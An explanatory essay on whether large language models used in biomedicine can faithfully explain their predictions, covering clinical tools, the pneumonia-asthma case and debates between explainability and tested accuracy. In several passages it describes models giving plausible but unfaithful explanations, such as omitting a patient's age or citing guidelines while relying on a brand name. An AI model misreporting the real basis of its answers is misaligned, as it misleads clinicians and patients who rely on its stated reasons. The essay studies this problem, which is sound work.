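# Explaining the predictions of large language models in high-stakes biomedicine

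## Language models in biomedicine and the basis of their predictions

A large language model is a neural network that computes which words are likely to follow a given text. Developers train it on very large collections of text, and most people use one through a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Doctors, patients and biologists now ask these models questions they used to ask a colleague or a specialist, such as what a patient has, how urgent it is, and which drug is worth testing. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, OpenEvidence, an AI platform for clinicians' questions, grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About half of users' queries concerned clinical decisions.

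A prediction here is any output that states what is or will be the case, or what someone should do, such as a diagnosis, a risk, a choice of treatment or the expected result of an experiment. Models usually attach reasons to their predictions. Those reasons may be medically sound and convincing to a doctor but still have little to do with what led the model to its answer.

### From a patient description to an answer

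Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models short patient descriptions and asked for a diagnosis. In one case, the model has to predict whether a man between 40 and 50 has heart disease. His chest pain is not typical of heart disease, and his blood pressure, cholesterol and resting ECG (the trace of the heart's electrical activity) are normal. He also has a flat ST segment, a stretch of the ECG trace whose shape during exercise can point to poor blood supply to the heart.

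The software first cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. In each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the numbers at "pain" come to depend on the earlier word "nonanginal", and further arithmetic transforms the result. The numbers the model computes in this process are its activations. They differ from one text to the next, while the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training has fixed, stay the same for every patient. The model uses the activations at the last position to compute a probability for each possible next token, such as 0.7 for "Yes" and 0.3 for "No". The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token.

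Language models usually pick each token partly by chance, so the same input can produce a different output on a second run, as Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2025) point out in *Explainability in the age of large language models for healthcare*. Operators can reduce this variation with a setting called temperature. The process contains no written rule, such as "flat ST segment and over 60 means heart disease", that somebody could look up. A model may behave as if it followed such a rule, but someone has to reconstruct the rule from the model's behaviour or activations. The aim of such a reconstruction is to find the basis of the prediction, which is the inputs and internal computation that caused the model to give this output and not another.

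Many current models write step-by-step text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of reasoning in medical language models, traces how this began as a prompting technique, in which users got a model to break a problem into intermediate steps, and how developers then started to train models to do it by default. Every token the model writes becomes input for the tokens after it, so a chain of thought can change the answer. But the chain of thought is itself output, and reading it does not reveal the activations that produced it. The patient's age could have pushed the computation towards "Yes" early on while the text discusses the ECG.

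The same goes for any other self-explanation, meaning a model's stated reasons for its answer. When the model gives these reasons after answering, "Yes" is already part of the input, and the model generates the sort of text that tends to follow a question, that answer and a request for reasons.

### A clinic, a chatbot and a laboratory

How much the basis of a prediction matters depends on who acts on the prediction. In 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, a tool called AI Consult checks the notes that clinicians type during a visit. It is an example of clinical decision support, software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in June 2026, explains that OpenAI's model GPT-4o processes the notes and returns written advice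 with a green signal for no issues, yellow for minor ones or red for critical concerns. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes the case of a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinician, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. The tool showed a yellow box with advice to check his heart because his heart rate was elevated. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect.

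Had the signal been green, by her own account, the child would have gone home. That is one way for a wrong prediction to do damage here. Bad advice is the other, and it seems to be fairly rare: a panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 outputs behind red alerts and judged 42 of them somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate, against 918 that were mostly or definitely safe. Clinicians followed the advice in full in only 195 of those 1,000 encounters, though, and the panel thought their decision to follow it or not was unjustified in 716. So good advice went to waste far more often than bad advice appeared. (Treatment failed in about 2% of patients with or without the tool, and the trial found no significant difference.)

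When a patient asks a chatbot directly, no clinician checks the answer. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and reported within weeks that about 40 million people used it daily. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) summarises the first independent safety test. Researchers wrote 60 scenarios, from minor complaints to emergencies, and had three physicians decide how urgent each one was. They ran each scenario under 16 conditions, varying details such as the patient's race or lack of insurance. The tool handled textbook emergencies such as stroke well, but it underestimated the urgency of more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* names two of the emergencies it underestimated, diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood) and impending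 respiratory failure. In these cases the tool advised getting an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours, a delay that can be fatal. Later versions may do better than the one tested.

In the laboratory, predictions concern experiments that nobody has run yet. *Robin* (Ghareeb, 2026) describes a system of cooperating AI agents that proposed existing drugs as treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of irreversible sight loss. One was ripasudil, which was already in clinical use. According to Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)*, ripasudil worked in cell culture, and the system then proposed a follow-up experiment on gene activity, which pointed to a possible mechanism.

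Models can also choose experiments poorly. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratory records, withheld what the laboratory had decided, and asked five recent models to choose the next step. The best model met 40.8% of the grading criteria, and none met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. The three researchers work for a company that sells this kind of data, so they have some interest in the benchmark being hard. In one task, a compound that kills cells also strongly activated NF-κB, a signalling pathway, early on. The records did not show whether NF-κB caused the cell deaths or merely accompanied them. Four of the five models designed the experiment that would settle this but ranked it second.

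A laboratory that followed the ranking would harm nobody, but it would spend weeks growing cells and use up material on a less useful question. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts this with mathematics, where a program can check a candidate solution at negligible cost. A biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, so a disappointing result may not show whether the idea was wrong or the experiment tested it poorly.

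### Two patients who differ only in age

Mayne and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses two patients differently when their profiles differ only in age. To make this concrete, suppose one patient is the man described above, who is between 40 and 50, and the other is a man between 60 and 70 with the same chest pain, the same ECG and an otherwise identical profile. The model predicts heart disease for the older man but not for the younger one. When the doctor asks why the older man got this diagnosis, the model writes that his chest pain and the flat ST segment on his ECG point to heart disease, but it doesn't mention his age.

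Both men have the chest pain and the flat ST segment, so these findings can't account for the difference between the answers. The difference must come from age or chance, and the doctor can all but rule out chance by running each description several times. The younger man is a counterfactual for the older one: a case that differs from the original in a chosen respect, and so shows how that change affects the model's answer. The chest pain and the ECG may still influence the prediction, since removing them from the older man's description might also change the answer. But age is part of the basis of the prediction, and the explanation leaves it out.

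The explanation may still be a decent justification, that is, a set of reasons that support the answer as true or sensible, whether or not they caused the model to give it. A flat ST segment does count in favour of heart disease. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the point in general terms: sound argument for solving a task is independent of how the model decides, and one should not confuse it with faithfulness. A cardiologist who had never seen the model could write an excellent justification of its diagnosis. (Age would have been a respectable reason too, since heart disease becomes more common with age. Nothing in the example suggests that the model had something shameful to hide.)

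*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws the standard distinction between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that produced the prediction. The model's remarks about chest pain and ECG are plausible because they sound like what a colleague would say, but they are unfaithful at least in omitting the role of age. A faithful explanation would be roughly that, given these findings, the answer depended on age and would have been no for a man of 45.

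Plausibility doesn't guarantee a justification either. If the model had backed its diagnosis with a clinical trial that does not exist, a busy cardiologist might well have accepted the explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing about the prediction, regardless of whether the model was correct. A faithful explanation can also be implausible. If the model had relied on a turn of phrase that heart clinics use in their notes, it would have used a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the data without being medically relevant. An explanation that named the phrase would not persuade a doctor of the diagnosis, but it would be useful to her because it would reveal the shortcut.

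Even if the model relied on something as innocent as the man's age, leaving age out of the explanation can mislead the doctor. She knows that older men have more heart disease. If she believes that the model used only the chest pain and the ECG, she may raise her estimate to account for his age, which counts age twice. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They write that in such a setting, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful "may be the worst-case scenario".

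The doctor can sometimes protect herself by reading the explanation more carefully. In one of the asthma scenarios in the ChatGPT Health test, the tool listed early warning signs of respiratory failure in its explanation, yet still advised the patient to wait. An attentive reader with some medical knowledge could have noticed that the stated reasons contradicted the advice. But nothing looks wrong in the model's explanation for the older man, and the problem only appears once someone gives the model the younger man's case.

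Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspecting it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides.

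The usual way of training language models gives some reason to expect explanations that are plausible but not necessarily faithful. In one common stage, people compare several outputs and mark the one they prefer, a second network learns to predict these preferences, and the developers adjust the language model towards outputs that score well. The people comparing outputs see the text but not the model's activations, so they can reward an explanation for being clear, sensible and medically sound, but not for being faithful. The explanations may still be true, but how well they are written is weak evidence about the basis of the prediction, and researchers who test the reasons medical models give often find them inadequate. These tests are indirect because nobody can simply observe the decision process, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions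 that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. There is also the question of how much an explanation can leave out and still count as faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather grade faithfulness than treat it as all or nothing.

### One prediction and the whole system

People who ask for an explanation of a medical AI sometimes want a description of the system rather than an account of its outputs. Mesinovic and colleagues use separate terms for these. *Interpretability* is how well people can make sense of the outputs in terms of the input features. *Transparency* concerns the system's motivation, design and implementation, which a developer can document.

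AI Consult is unusually well documented. Agweyu and colleagues name the model release (GPT-4o, May 2025) and the temperature (0.1, which keeps the outputs of repeated runs similar). They also publish the complete prompt, including the severity thresholds for alerts, and report how the tool performed in a trial that enrolled 9,691 patients. They warn that language models are trained largely on data from high-income health systems, so they may fit Kenyan patients and Kenyan clinical notes poorly. They cannot inspect the model's internals because GPT-4o's weights are not public.

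Njeri cannot tell from any of this why the infant's notes produced a yellow alert. His elevated heart rate is the obvious candidate, and one could check it by running the model again on the same notes with a normal heart rate. That check would apply only to this alert, whereas finding out how often yellow alerts are wrong requires validation on many patients. The trial excluded patients who needed immediate emergency stabilisation, so it provides little evidence about how the tool performs for them. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of an alert for such a patient would not supply that evidence.

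## Why explanation might be required, and the case for relying on tested accuracy

A trial can show how often a tool is wrong, but the result is one number for all patients. If a tool is right 95% of the time, about ten of its next 200 answers will be wrong, and a doctor who reads one of the 200 cannot tell from that figure whether hers is among the ten. The main argument for requiring explanations starts from this problem:

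1. People who act on high-stakes predictions must be able to detect errors in them.
2. A model's average accuracy doesn't show whether a particular prediction is an error.
3. Seeing the basis of the prediction would show this.
4. So someone must explain the basis of the prediction.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the doctor might detect the error by other means, such as repeating a blood test, asking a colleague or checking on the patient the next morning. So the argument also has to assume that such checks are unavailable, too slow or less informative than an explanation. That is plausible for a choice of chemotherapy, but less so for an ECG reading, because a cardiologist can look at the trace herself.

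The claim that seeing the basis would reveal the error needs support too. Its defenders often point to a pneumonia model from the 1990s.

### What the pneumonia data showed about asthma

In the mid-1990s, a project involving several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals would then admit the high-risk patients and treat the low-risk ones as outpatients, which is cheaper and, for people who don't need a hospital bed, also safer. As Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recounted in 2015, the most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted patient characteristics. (The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor,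 so guessing gives 0.5.)

The researchers also trained a system that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The team asked the project's doctors about this, since doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that they decided the pattern was probably real. Asthmatic patients tend to watch their breathing and seek care early, and hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that their risk fell below that of pneumonia patients in general.

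The rule was true of the records, but using it to make decisions about care would have been dangerous. The project's purpose was to decide who could stay at home, and a model that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk might have kept them from the intensive care that had lowered their risk. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem. The asthmatic patients in those records had received the same care, so the rule would have improved the model's score.

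The researchers inferred that the neural network must have learned the asthma pattern, since it had learned from the same data; they did not find the pattern by looking inside the network. They knew several ways to repair the network, such as retraining it without the asthmatic patients, but they abandoned it because they could not tell what else needed repair. For example, doctors might also have treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, and the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

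The 1990s team was right to worry about other patterns. When Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on data from 14,199 pneumonia patients, it assigned a lower risk to people with asthma, and also to people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that early and aggressive care also explains the last two patterns, which the 1990s team had missed.

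This is good evidence that reading a model can reveal errors that accuracy figures don't show, but weaker evidence for explaining each prediction to the doctor who receives it. The researchers found a pattern in a whole model before any patient was at risk, and they had time to discuss it. They also needed doctors who knew where hospitals sent asthmatic patients. Without such knowledge, people who read a model may not be able to explain the patterns they find. For example, the newer model shows a small jump in risk at about age 86, and Caruana and colleagues can't say whether doctors treat the very old differently or the jump is an artefact.

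The philosopher Alex John London drew a different lesson from the case in 2019. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on the question and found no consensus. They treat London as the leading representative of those who put accuracy first. In the passages they quote, he argues that the model was biased only if it was expected to estimate the risk of death independently of current care. Every patient's outcome in the data was affected by care. He adds that, with fuller records of who received which treatment, even a simple system would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care.

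Caruana agrees with much of this. He writes that an insurer predicting how many patients will die should keep the asthma rule, but a hospital deciding whom to admit should not. He and London disagree about the remedy. London is right that a careful person could have foreseen trouble without inspecting any model, by noticing that the tool would change the treatment that had produced the outcomes. But that warning applies to every patient in the data and doesn't identify which of them the tool would endanger. Reading the rule revealed the danger to asthmatics before anyone was sent home. A trial might also have revealed it, but only after some of them had died, and only if someone had thought to count their deaths separately.

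### What consent, appeals, responsibility and research would need

People also defend a requirement on grounds that have little to do with catching errors, and these call for different explanations.

A patient who accepts chemotherapy on a model's recommendation should understand what she is agreeing to. Opponents of requiring explanations reply, in Blackman and Veerapen's review, that informed consent has only ever covered risks and benefits, not mechanisms. That seems right, but a recommendation can contain a judgement the patient would want to make herself. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a patient and a clinician who cannot find out whether a recommendation assumes a certain tolerance for pain or puts a certain value on a longer life. Consent therefore requires an explanation, in lay terms, of what the recommendation aims at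 and what it gives up, but not a list of every input that influenced the model. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, think the main problem in such cases is a lack of choice. They would have the system rank several suitable treatments, with information about risks and side effects, instead of naming only the most effective one.

Someone who wants to appeal against a decision needs to know what it turned on. In a 2021 article in *Science*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues oppose a general requirement but make an exception for a system that would use predicted kidney damage to decide who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines. There they want a model with clear rules, fixed in advance, even if it is less accurate, because the procedure has to be fair. A patient who is refused a machine could then check whether the hospital applied the rule to the right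 data. A sensible justification written after the event would not help her if the decision had turned on something else. (What the law entitles her to is a separate matter.)

Doctors have to answer for what they do, and one author in Blackman and Veerapen's review describes a doctor as stuck when an opaque model contradicts her diagnosis. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors already answer for their use of MRI scanners that they can't fully explain. Blackman and Veerapen share this conclusion but reject the comparison, because the radiologists who interpret the scans understand the physics. They instead compare opaque models to clinical practice guidelines. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion without direct evidence, and doctors weigh them without being bound by them. Unlike an opaque model, though, a guideline is a public text in which doctors can read which findings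 lead to which recommendation.

How much explanation a clinician needs depends on whether she agrees with the model's recommendation. If she would have chosen the same treatment anyway, a good justification is enough, and she could write it herself. If she disagrees, a justification may still point her to a finding she overlooked, but she needs a faithful explanation to learn whether the model relied on something irrelevant.

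Researchers may hope that a model has found a relationship nobody knew about. For an explanation to help them, it must describe the model correctly, and the relationship must also hold in the body. The asthma rule correctly described what a model had learned, but it would have been a terrible guide to how asthma affects people with pneumonia. Yet an unfaithful explanation does the least harm in this kind of research, provided somebody tests the proposed relationship experimentally. Babic and colleagues, who distrust approximate explanations elsewhere, accept them as a source of hypotheses to test.

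### Drugs without a mechanism and reliable black boxes

Doctors used aspirin for many years before anyone understood how it works, and they still prescribe lithium without a full account of its action. According to Blackman and Veerapen, London argues that medicine's knowledge of causes is so patchy that well-run tests are often a better guide than the theories meant to explain their results. London gives the example of radical mastectomy, which surgeons long preferred because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. It took a series of clinical trials to show that this was false, and by then patients had lost more tissue than necessary. If a hospital now chose a less accurate model because its predictions came with explanations, that choice would harm the patients whose disease the model missed.

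This is a strong argument against trusting explanations in place of tests, but the analogy between models and drugs is less convincing. Véliz and colleagues note that the way aspirin works stays constant over time, while many algorithms change as they take in new information. One author in Blackman and Veerapen's review points out that a doctor who prescribes lithium doesn't know how it acts, but she does know which facts about the patient she weighed, and she might decide differently for someone unlike the people in the trials. The basis of a model's prediction corresponds to her reasons for prescribing, not to the drug's action in the brain. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can compare her patient with the model's training data without any explanation of its output, though this is possible only if the developer has described those data.

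Durán and Jongsma offer a more general theory of why one may trust a system one can't follow, which they call computational reliabilism. Someone is justified in believing a result if the process behind it yields trustworthy results most of the time. They imagine a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff may believe that a given dose is right because the system is reliable, even if nobody can retrace the calculation. Evidence of reliability comes from four places:

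- verification and validation, which compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of it
- the record of earlier successes and failures with such systems
- the judgement of experts

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations cannot justify trust in an opaque program. Suppose a second program displays which features of a mole led the first program to diagnose skin cancer. The second program is opaque too, so we would also need a reason to trust its display. This is a fair warning against accepting such displays unchecked, but it doesn't establish their conclusion. If tests can justify trust in an opaque diagnostic program, they can justify trust in an opaque explainer as well. One can alter the feature that the explainer highlights and see whether the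 diagnosis changes. A reliabilist has no reason to reject such evidence, and Durán and Jongsma ultimately count transparency among the things that contribute to reliability.

They also don't think a reliable result settles what to do. An algorithm may correctly identify a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups put safety first, and an explanation of the algorithm wouldn't settle their disagreement.

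A reliable algorithm can also become unreliable. In an example from Véliz and colleagues, an algorithm correctly predicts more severe cancer in patients from a postcode with a toxic factory. If the factory later closes and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may start to overestimate how severe their cancer is. Any unnecessary operations that result would be hard to recognise, because a patient who recovers from surgery looks the same whether or not she needed it. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised trials could reveal the overtreatment. But a doctor who learned that the postcode had changed the prediction could also raise the alarm, if she knew about the factory.

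### Explanations that reassure without informing

Babic and colleagues criticise the practice of fitting a second, simpler model to an opaque model's outputs and presenting the simple one as the explanation. The opaque model still makes the predictions. The simple model cannot match it perfectly, because then the opaque one would be unnecessary, and it often fits well only for cases similar to the one being explained. The reasons a doctor reads may therefore not be the ones that produced the prediction. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", because the doctor thinks she understands the model, and may become more confident in it, without having learned how it works. The technique can also give quite different explanations for two nearly identical images, and it can mislead people investigating a mistake.

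In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) doubt that current methods can help with decisions about individual patients, and they caution against requiring explainability. Heat maps, for example, colour the parts of a scan that mattered most to a model. If the colour falls on a kidney, a doctor will assume that the model recognised the kidney, but it may have responded to something else in the same place. Researchers who tested such maps in 2022 also judged them too unreliable to validate individual decisions, according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports from one of Ghassemi's talks that she does see a use for explanations in auditing and monitoring systems, which fits the asthma case.

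Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, think the heat-map problem depends on the data. Unlike a single pixel, a glucose value in a patient record has meaning by itself, so a clinician who learns that a prediction rested on glucose and body mass index can judge whether that is sensible. They add that researchers misuse p-values all the time, yet nobody concludes that they should stop using statistics. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, defend explanations produced after the fact as useful, though no "silver bullet".

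Babic and colleagues instead want more clinical trials, and more freedom for users to vary the inputs and see the resulting outputs. The second proposal is closer to an explanation than they suggest. If a doctor re-enters the older man's heart-disease case with a younger age and the diagnosis disappears, she learns that it depended partly on his age. She can learn this without using a second model or trusting anything the first model wrote about itself.

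### Models that people can read directly

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin took a third position in 2019. She would keep black boxes out of sensitive fields such as medicine, Durán and Jongsma report, and use models that are interpretable by construction. The newer pneumonia model is one of these. Its authors call it a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, and it computes a risk score as a sum:

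score = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

Anyone can inspect each f as a curve, or as a coloured grid if it covers a pair of features. The probability of death is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). A score of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of roughly 10%, close to the overall death rate of about 11%. A fever above 41.5°C would add at least one point to that score, raising the risk to about 23% or more. Setting the asthma curve to zero or redrawing it removes the asthma rule.

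The explanation here is faithful because the model calculates its prediction by computing this sum, but it still needs careful reading. The model shows no difference in risk between heart rates of 40 and 120 because the dataset contains no values in that range. It lists heart rate as 0 for the 91% of patients whose rate was normal or unmeasured.

On the pneumonia data, the readable model was at least as accurate as random forests, an opaque method, with an AUC of 0.858 against 0.846. On a task with 3,956 features per patient, predicting readmission to hospital within 30 days, it practically tied with the best opaque model. Blackman and Veerapen argue that, in principle, the best readable algorithm can at most match the best algorithm overall, because readable algorithms are a subset of all algorithms. This is true but doesn't settle much, because developers don't have the best possible algorithm,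 only whatever they managed to train on limited data. Rudin's supporters argue that requiring a model to be readable can keep it from fitting quirks of a benchmark that won't recur in the next hospital.

The case for interpretable models is strongest where the inputs are meaningful in themselves, such as age or a lab value. Babic and colleagues expect a real loss of accuracy for images and genetic sequences, and they think requiring interpretability everywhere would mean giving up deep learning. But for tasks like the pneumonia one, whoever proposes an opaque model should probably have to justify it.

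### Where testing can replace explanation

Detecting abnormal heart rhythms from an ECG is close to the ideal case for relying on tested accuracy. The possible answers are fixed, specialists can check an answer by reading the same trace, and the result comes quickly. If the patients and machines also stay much the same, past accuracy is a good guide to future accuracy. An explanation would add little, and Babic and colleagues use this task as their example of one where accuracy matters more than understanding.

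Accuracy is hard to establish by testing when a disease is rare, because a small number of cases can't rule out a high error rate. Suppose a tool has correctly diagnosed all 20 known patients with some condition. If its true error rate were 14%, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 20 right (0.86^20 ≈ 0.049). With no errors in 2,000 patients, the same calculation would put the upper limit on the error rate at 0.15%. For many rare conditions, there aren't 2,000 patients, or they are spread across several continents.

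A change of setting can also make tested accuracy unreliable. One publication in Blackman and Veerapen's review describes a model for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during training but couldn't grade many of the images taken in poorly lit rooms at a Thai hospital. An explanation wouldn't have solved that problem, and Blackman and Veerapen are right that an explainable model can fail in a new hospital just as an opaque one can. But when a change is harder to notice than poor lighting, it helps to know what the model relied on when it worked.

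Treatment can also hide the outcome needed to test a prediction. If doctors give antibiotics whenever an algorithm predicts sepsis and the baby stays well, nobody learns whether the prediction was right. The asthma data had this problem, and so will data from any tool that works by changing care. Randomised trials avoid it by comparing whole groups, but they are slow and expensive. Cinà and colleagues suggest using explanations earlier, to discard clinically implausible models before anyone enrols patients. They see no need to choose between validation and explanation, since thorough evaluation should happen anyway.

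Such trials are still uncommon for language models. In *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging*, Babu, Nehemiah and colleagues (2026) found early pilots but few randomised trials of clinical decision support built on language models, and concluded that the evidence doesn't support routine use without a clinician's supervision. The Nairobi trial of AI Consult is one of the exceptions. In the laboratory there is often no record of accuracy at all, because models are used to predict the results of experiments that nobody has done.

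Explanation does not always work where testing fails. Blackman and Veerapen describe a dilemma. If a clinician has other knowledge to judge a recommendation by, she can safely use an opaque tool alongside it. If she has none, she can't assess the explanation either, and must rely on the tool's record as though it were opaque. The dilemma leaves out the common case where she can check an answer she could not have found herself. Once AI Consult had told the Kenyan clinician to check the infant's heart, she could listen for herself, which helped her whether or not his heart rate had triggered the alert. So a justification that points to something the reader can verify is sometimes enough to expose an error or confirm a correct answer.

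The claim that clinicians would catch more errors if they were given explanations is empirical, and it is the least secure step in the original argument.

### Whether physicians meet the same standard

Doctors often can't say why they reached a diagnosis, or they give reasons that occurred to them afterwards. Durán and Jongsma cite work arguing that people accept such after-the-fact explanations from human decision-makers, so demanding full transparency from AI holds it to a higher standard than humans. Blackman and Veerapen note that, by some estimates, up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms. Doctors call a disease idiopathic when they don't know its cause, and they reach other diagnoses by ruling out the alternatives. If patients can consent to treatment when doctors can't fully explain their condition, the argument goes, they can also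 consent to treatment based on an opaque model.

The comparison confuses explaining a disease with explaining a diagnosis. A doctor who tells a patient that the cause of his disease is unknown can usually still say why she thinks he has it: the scan was clear, the antibodies were absent, and nothing else fits. With an opaque model, the reasons for the diagnosis are missing.

Physicians' accounts of their own thinking would often fail a strict test of faithfulness, but there are reasons to hold models to a stricter standard. Patients don't rely on a doctor's self-knowledge alone. Doctors train for years under supervision, their colleagues share enough of their background to guess where they are likely to go wrong, and they can lose their licences. A doctor's mistakes also stay mostly among her own patients, whereas a platform with 700,000 users can repeat the same mistake in many clinics on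 one day. A stricter standard is also easier to apply to a model. A tester can give a model the same case twice within seconds, changing only the patient's age from 45 to 65, without the first answer affecting the second, whereas a cardiologist would remember the first version.

### From fixed classifiers to language models

Most of this debate concerned programs that sort scans or records into a fixed set of categories, and not all of it applies to large language models. Reliabilism is weakened most, because a program that measures one thing has a definite reliability, while a chatbot may be excellent on drug interactions and poor on rashes, and its developers can't know in advance which kind of question users will ask. Mesinovic and colleagues note that new versions arrive quickly and further training can shift a model's behaviour, so last year's test may have been of a model no longer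 in use. A developer can partly address these problems by keeping the model version, the prompt and the task fixed, as the makers of AI Consult did. The advice to compare one's patient with the training data helps little when those data are a large part of the internet.

Rudin's position remains an argument about which kind of model to choose. A language model has no asthma curve to redraw, so requiring interpretability by construction would in practice rule it out. That may be the right decision for a task with a few dozen well-defined inputs, but no additive model is available to replace a language model when the input is a patient's rambling account of three weeks of symptoms.

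The objection from ersatz understanding applies differently to language models. A language model's self-explanation doesn't come from a second model fitted to its outputs, so Babic and colleagues' proof that such a model must differ from the original doesn't apply. A chain of thought can even help produce the answer. But false confidence is a greater worry, because a language model's fluent clinical prose sounds like a colleague explaining her reasoning, whereas a heat map looks like technical output.

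The argument from undetected errors still applies to large language models, and open-ended use strengthens it, because average accuracy is a weaker guide to any one answer when the questions are more varied. The arguments from consent and responsibility also still apply, though a clear justification that people can check addresses a good part of both concerns.

Mesinovic and colleagues argue that language models in healthcare must be explainable, with stricter requirements for riskier uses. Administrative work needs only basic traceability. Decision support under a clinician's supervision needs a stepwise rationale checked against guidelines, and autonomous triage needs full transparency and auditability. Scaling the requirement to the risk is sensible, but their example of a faithfulness metric would let unfaithful explanations pass. They suggest checking whether a model's explanation for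 recommending a blood-pressure drug agrees with clinical guidelines. This can show that the recommendation is justified, but not that the explanation gives the model's actual reason. A model that chose the drug because the notes mentioned a brand name could easily pass by citing the guidelines.

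## What makes an explanation adequate

Whether an explanation is adequate depends on who needs it and what for. If a model chooses a drug because of its brand name but cites guidelines in its explanation, the explanation may still help a doctor decide whether to prescribe the drug, but it will not help a developer predict what the model will do when the notes mention a different brand.

In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) define a prediction as explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give that audience the information it needs to draw the inferences required for a given purpose. Their example is a model that predicts whether patients with severe disorders of consciousness will recover. The model is a weighted sum of nine inputs, such as the patient's age and the activity in certain brain areas, and it was correct for about 88% of patients in an external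 test.

Anyone can read this model's weights, and that is probably enough for neuroscientists, because they can compare the weights with earlier findings about the same brain areas. A hospital with a different mix of patients needs more. Depression and antidepressants, among other things, affect activity in those areas, and nobody knows how much they would distort the predictions. Nyrup and Robinson also imagine a doctor who must decide which of two patients to treat first, one with a predicted score of 18 and a negative blood test, the other with a score of 13 and a positive test. She would have to know whether the test and the scan detect the same process in the brain, and she can't learn that from the weights. The explanation of the model is short and faithful in all three situations, but the hospital and the doctor also need knowledge about the brain that they don't have.

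### Five readers of one diagnosis

Take again the two men who differ only in age, and the model's explanation of its diagnosis, which leaves out the older man's age.

The patient's physician has to decide whether to order more tests. She needs findings she can check, and she needs to know that the patient's age changed the model's answer, so that she doesn't count it again in her own assessment. The patient wants to know how worried he should be, what happens next and whether the model had his facts right. He doesn't need to be told about the ST segment, but if his record contains the wrong year of birth, "your age made the difference" is the one sentence that would let him correct the mistake.

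An explanation of one case is of little use to the developer, who wants to know at what age the answer flips, whether it flips at the same age for women, and what to change in the training if it shouldn't. A regulator would ask whether the use of age is medically defensible and whether it holds up across all the patients the tool is meant for. A biologist is interested in the arteries themselves, so even a perfectly faithful report that the model used age gives her only a starting point. Age stands in for decades of smoking, blood pressure and fatty deposits, and she would need evidence from outside the model to separate them.

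Companies also want explanations to increase customers' trust, which *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) lists among the reasons for explaining AI. A false explanation could increase trust just as well as a true one, which raises the worry that any explanation could count as adequate if adequacy is defined relative to purposes.

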